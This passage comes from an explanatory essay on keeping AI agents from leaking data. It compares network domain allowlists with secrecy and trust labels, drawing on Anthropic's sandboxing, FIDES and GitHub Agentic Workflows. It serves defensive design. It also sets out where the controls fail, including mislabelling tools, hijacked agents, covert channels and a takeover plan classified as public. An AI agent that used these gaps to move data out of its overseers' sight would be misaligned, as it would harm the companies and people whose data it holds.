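The two controls block harmless work for different reasons. A domain list blocks sites that nobody anticipated, so it causes the most trouble for agents that do open-ended research, while a label check does so for agents that read varied private material and then contact many people.

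The available figures measure different things. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that running commands in a sandbox that restricts both file and network access reduced prompts by 84%. This reduction saves people a lot of attention, but it doesn't show how much work the network restrictions prevented. The FIDES tests counted lost tasks, but they used labels for trust as well as secrecy and included no agent with a domain list for comparison.

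A label check also depends on tools to report labels accurately. If a mail server leaves a name off a message's list of readers, the check will block replies to someone entitled to receive them. If the server marks a private message as public, the check will let the contents go anywhere. An attacker who controls a tool could mislabel data deliberately. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a user approves it, so a company can't rely on inspecting the tool once.

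As one protection, the company's own software can set a minimum label for each tool. The payroll server could then give a result a stricter label than "personnel department only" but never a looser one. A remote tool also receives whatever the agent sends it, so the outbound check should treat the tool's operator as a reader.

A domain list doesn't need such reports, but it relies on the name a program gives when it connects and on the owners of listed sites to control what other people can do there.

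### Using both controls

The two controls can work together. The network limits where data can go at all, and the labels decide what each permitted destination may receive. An agent may then send data *x* to the recipients *R* at domain *d* only if:

*d* ∈ *L* and *R* ⊆ *S*(*x*)

GitHub has built much of such a system for Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents automatically on repositories. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent works in an isolated container with firewalled internet access. Its requests to MCP tools go through a separate gateway, and those to the model through another proxy. The gateway and proxy hold the access keys, so the agent has no keys to leak.

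The agent also can't change anything on GitHub directly. It can read GitHub through one tool, while another stores its proposed issues, comments and pull requests until it has finished. Ordinary software then checks that the workflow's author permitted each type of change, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. These controls would restrict a leak through GitHub's domain more effectively than a domain list could, although a filter for secrets may miss a salary.

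GitHub has added labels to this design. According to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, each item receives a trust level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has approved it. The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the software hides anything below it from the agent. For instance, a code review agent might see only merged code, while an agent that sorts bug reports might also see text from outside contributors.

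The system also has secrecy labels, but GitHub Next says they are tracked but not yet enforced, so a workflow could still leak data from one repository to another. Under the planned rule, each label is a set of tags identifying private sources. An agent may read an item only if the agent's label already includes all of the item's tags. It may write only to places whose labels include all of the agent's tags. An agent with a private repository's tag could therefore write to that repository but not to a public issue, which has no tags.

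Unlike the context label in FIDES, this label is set before the agent reads anything, so the agent can't lose permissions halfway through a task because of something it opened. But the rule would stop an agent with the private repository's tag from posting publicly even if the agent never looked at the repository.

GitHub Next separates the program that compares labels from the "guards" that assign them. A guard for GitHub includes rules about maintainers and merged code. Supporting another service, such as Slack, requires a new guard but no change to the comparison program, because that program treats tags as meaningless strings. The comparison program, which makes the final decision, can therefore stay small enough to examine closely.

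An office agent could use a similar arrangement. Suppose it has to check salaries against public tax tables and send the results to a payroll provider:

1. The network blocks every route out except a proxy and a tool gateway, and it filters name lookups as well.
2. The proxy's list contains only exact hosts, such as the payroll provider and the tax authority. Where a service allows it, the proxy also restricts the agent to the company's own account.
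3. Each entry on the list specifies what the destination may receive. The payroll provider may have salary data, but the tax authority's public website may have only public data.
4. The gateway compares labels before each tool call. For email, it looks up the actual recipients instead of treating the mail server as the reader.
5. The sandbox has one label that combines the labels of every file loaded into it. When that label becomes stricter, the proxy stops relaying traffic to destinations that may no longer receive the data.

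The last step deals with programs that open their own connections. The proxy can't determine which file an encrypted message came from, so it has to treat the message as if it could contain anything in the sandbox. Once the salary file is in the sandbox, no program can contact the tax authority's site. The agent should therefore download the tax tables before the salary file is added. Similarly, Codex by default allows internet access during set-up but not while the agent works.

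This design refuses whatever either control would refuse, so it still blocks an agent from sending public data to a new site. A company could make an exception when everything in the sandbox is public, but an unlabelled secret might then be sent to an unknown server. The exception makes sense for an agent that never has access to company files, but for one that does, keeping the strict list and adding sites on request seems better.

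Labels would also make logs more useful. Anthropic observes that after a hijacked agent leaks data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. If each entry also recorded the data's label and the receiving account, an investigator could search for confidential data sent to outsiders. GitHub already logs traffic at each boundary in Agentic Workflows, and points out that software can control communication anywhere it can observe it.

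Some leaks would get past both controls. If a classifier marks a takeover plan as public, the agent can send it to anyone it can reach through a listed service. A tired user may approve a release that the labels would have stopped. People entitled to read a message can forward it. An agent can also reveal a secret through its choice of permitted actions. GitHub's threat model excludes such covert channels.

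The controls can also contain mistakes. Anthropic reports that the well-tested parts of its products, such as the software that isolates virtual machines, have been dependable, and that its own proxy was the part that failed in the Cowork incident. Combining labels with a domain list requires more custom software than the list alone, including a gateway, labelling functions and rules for identifying accounts. A company that adds labels should therefore keep its network restrictions simple and separate, so that a fault in the labelling software can't also open the network.
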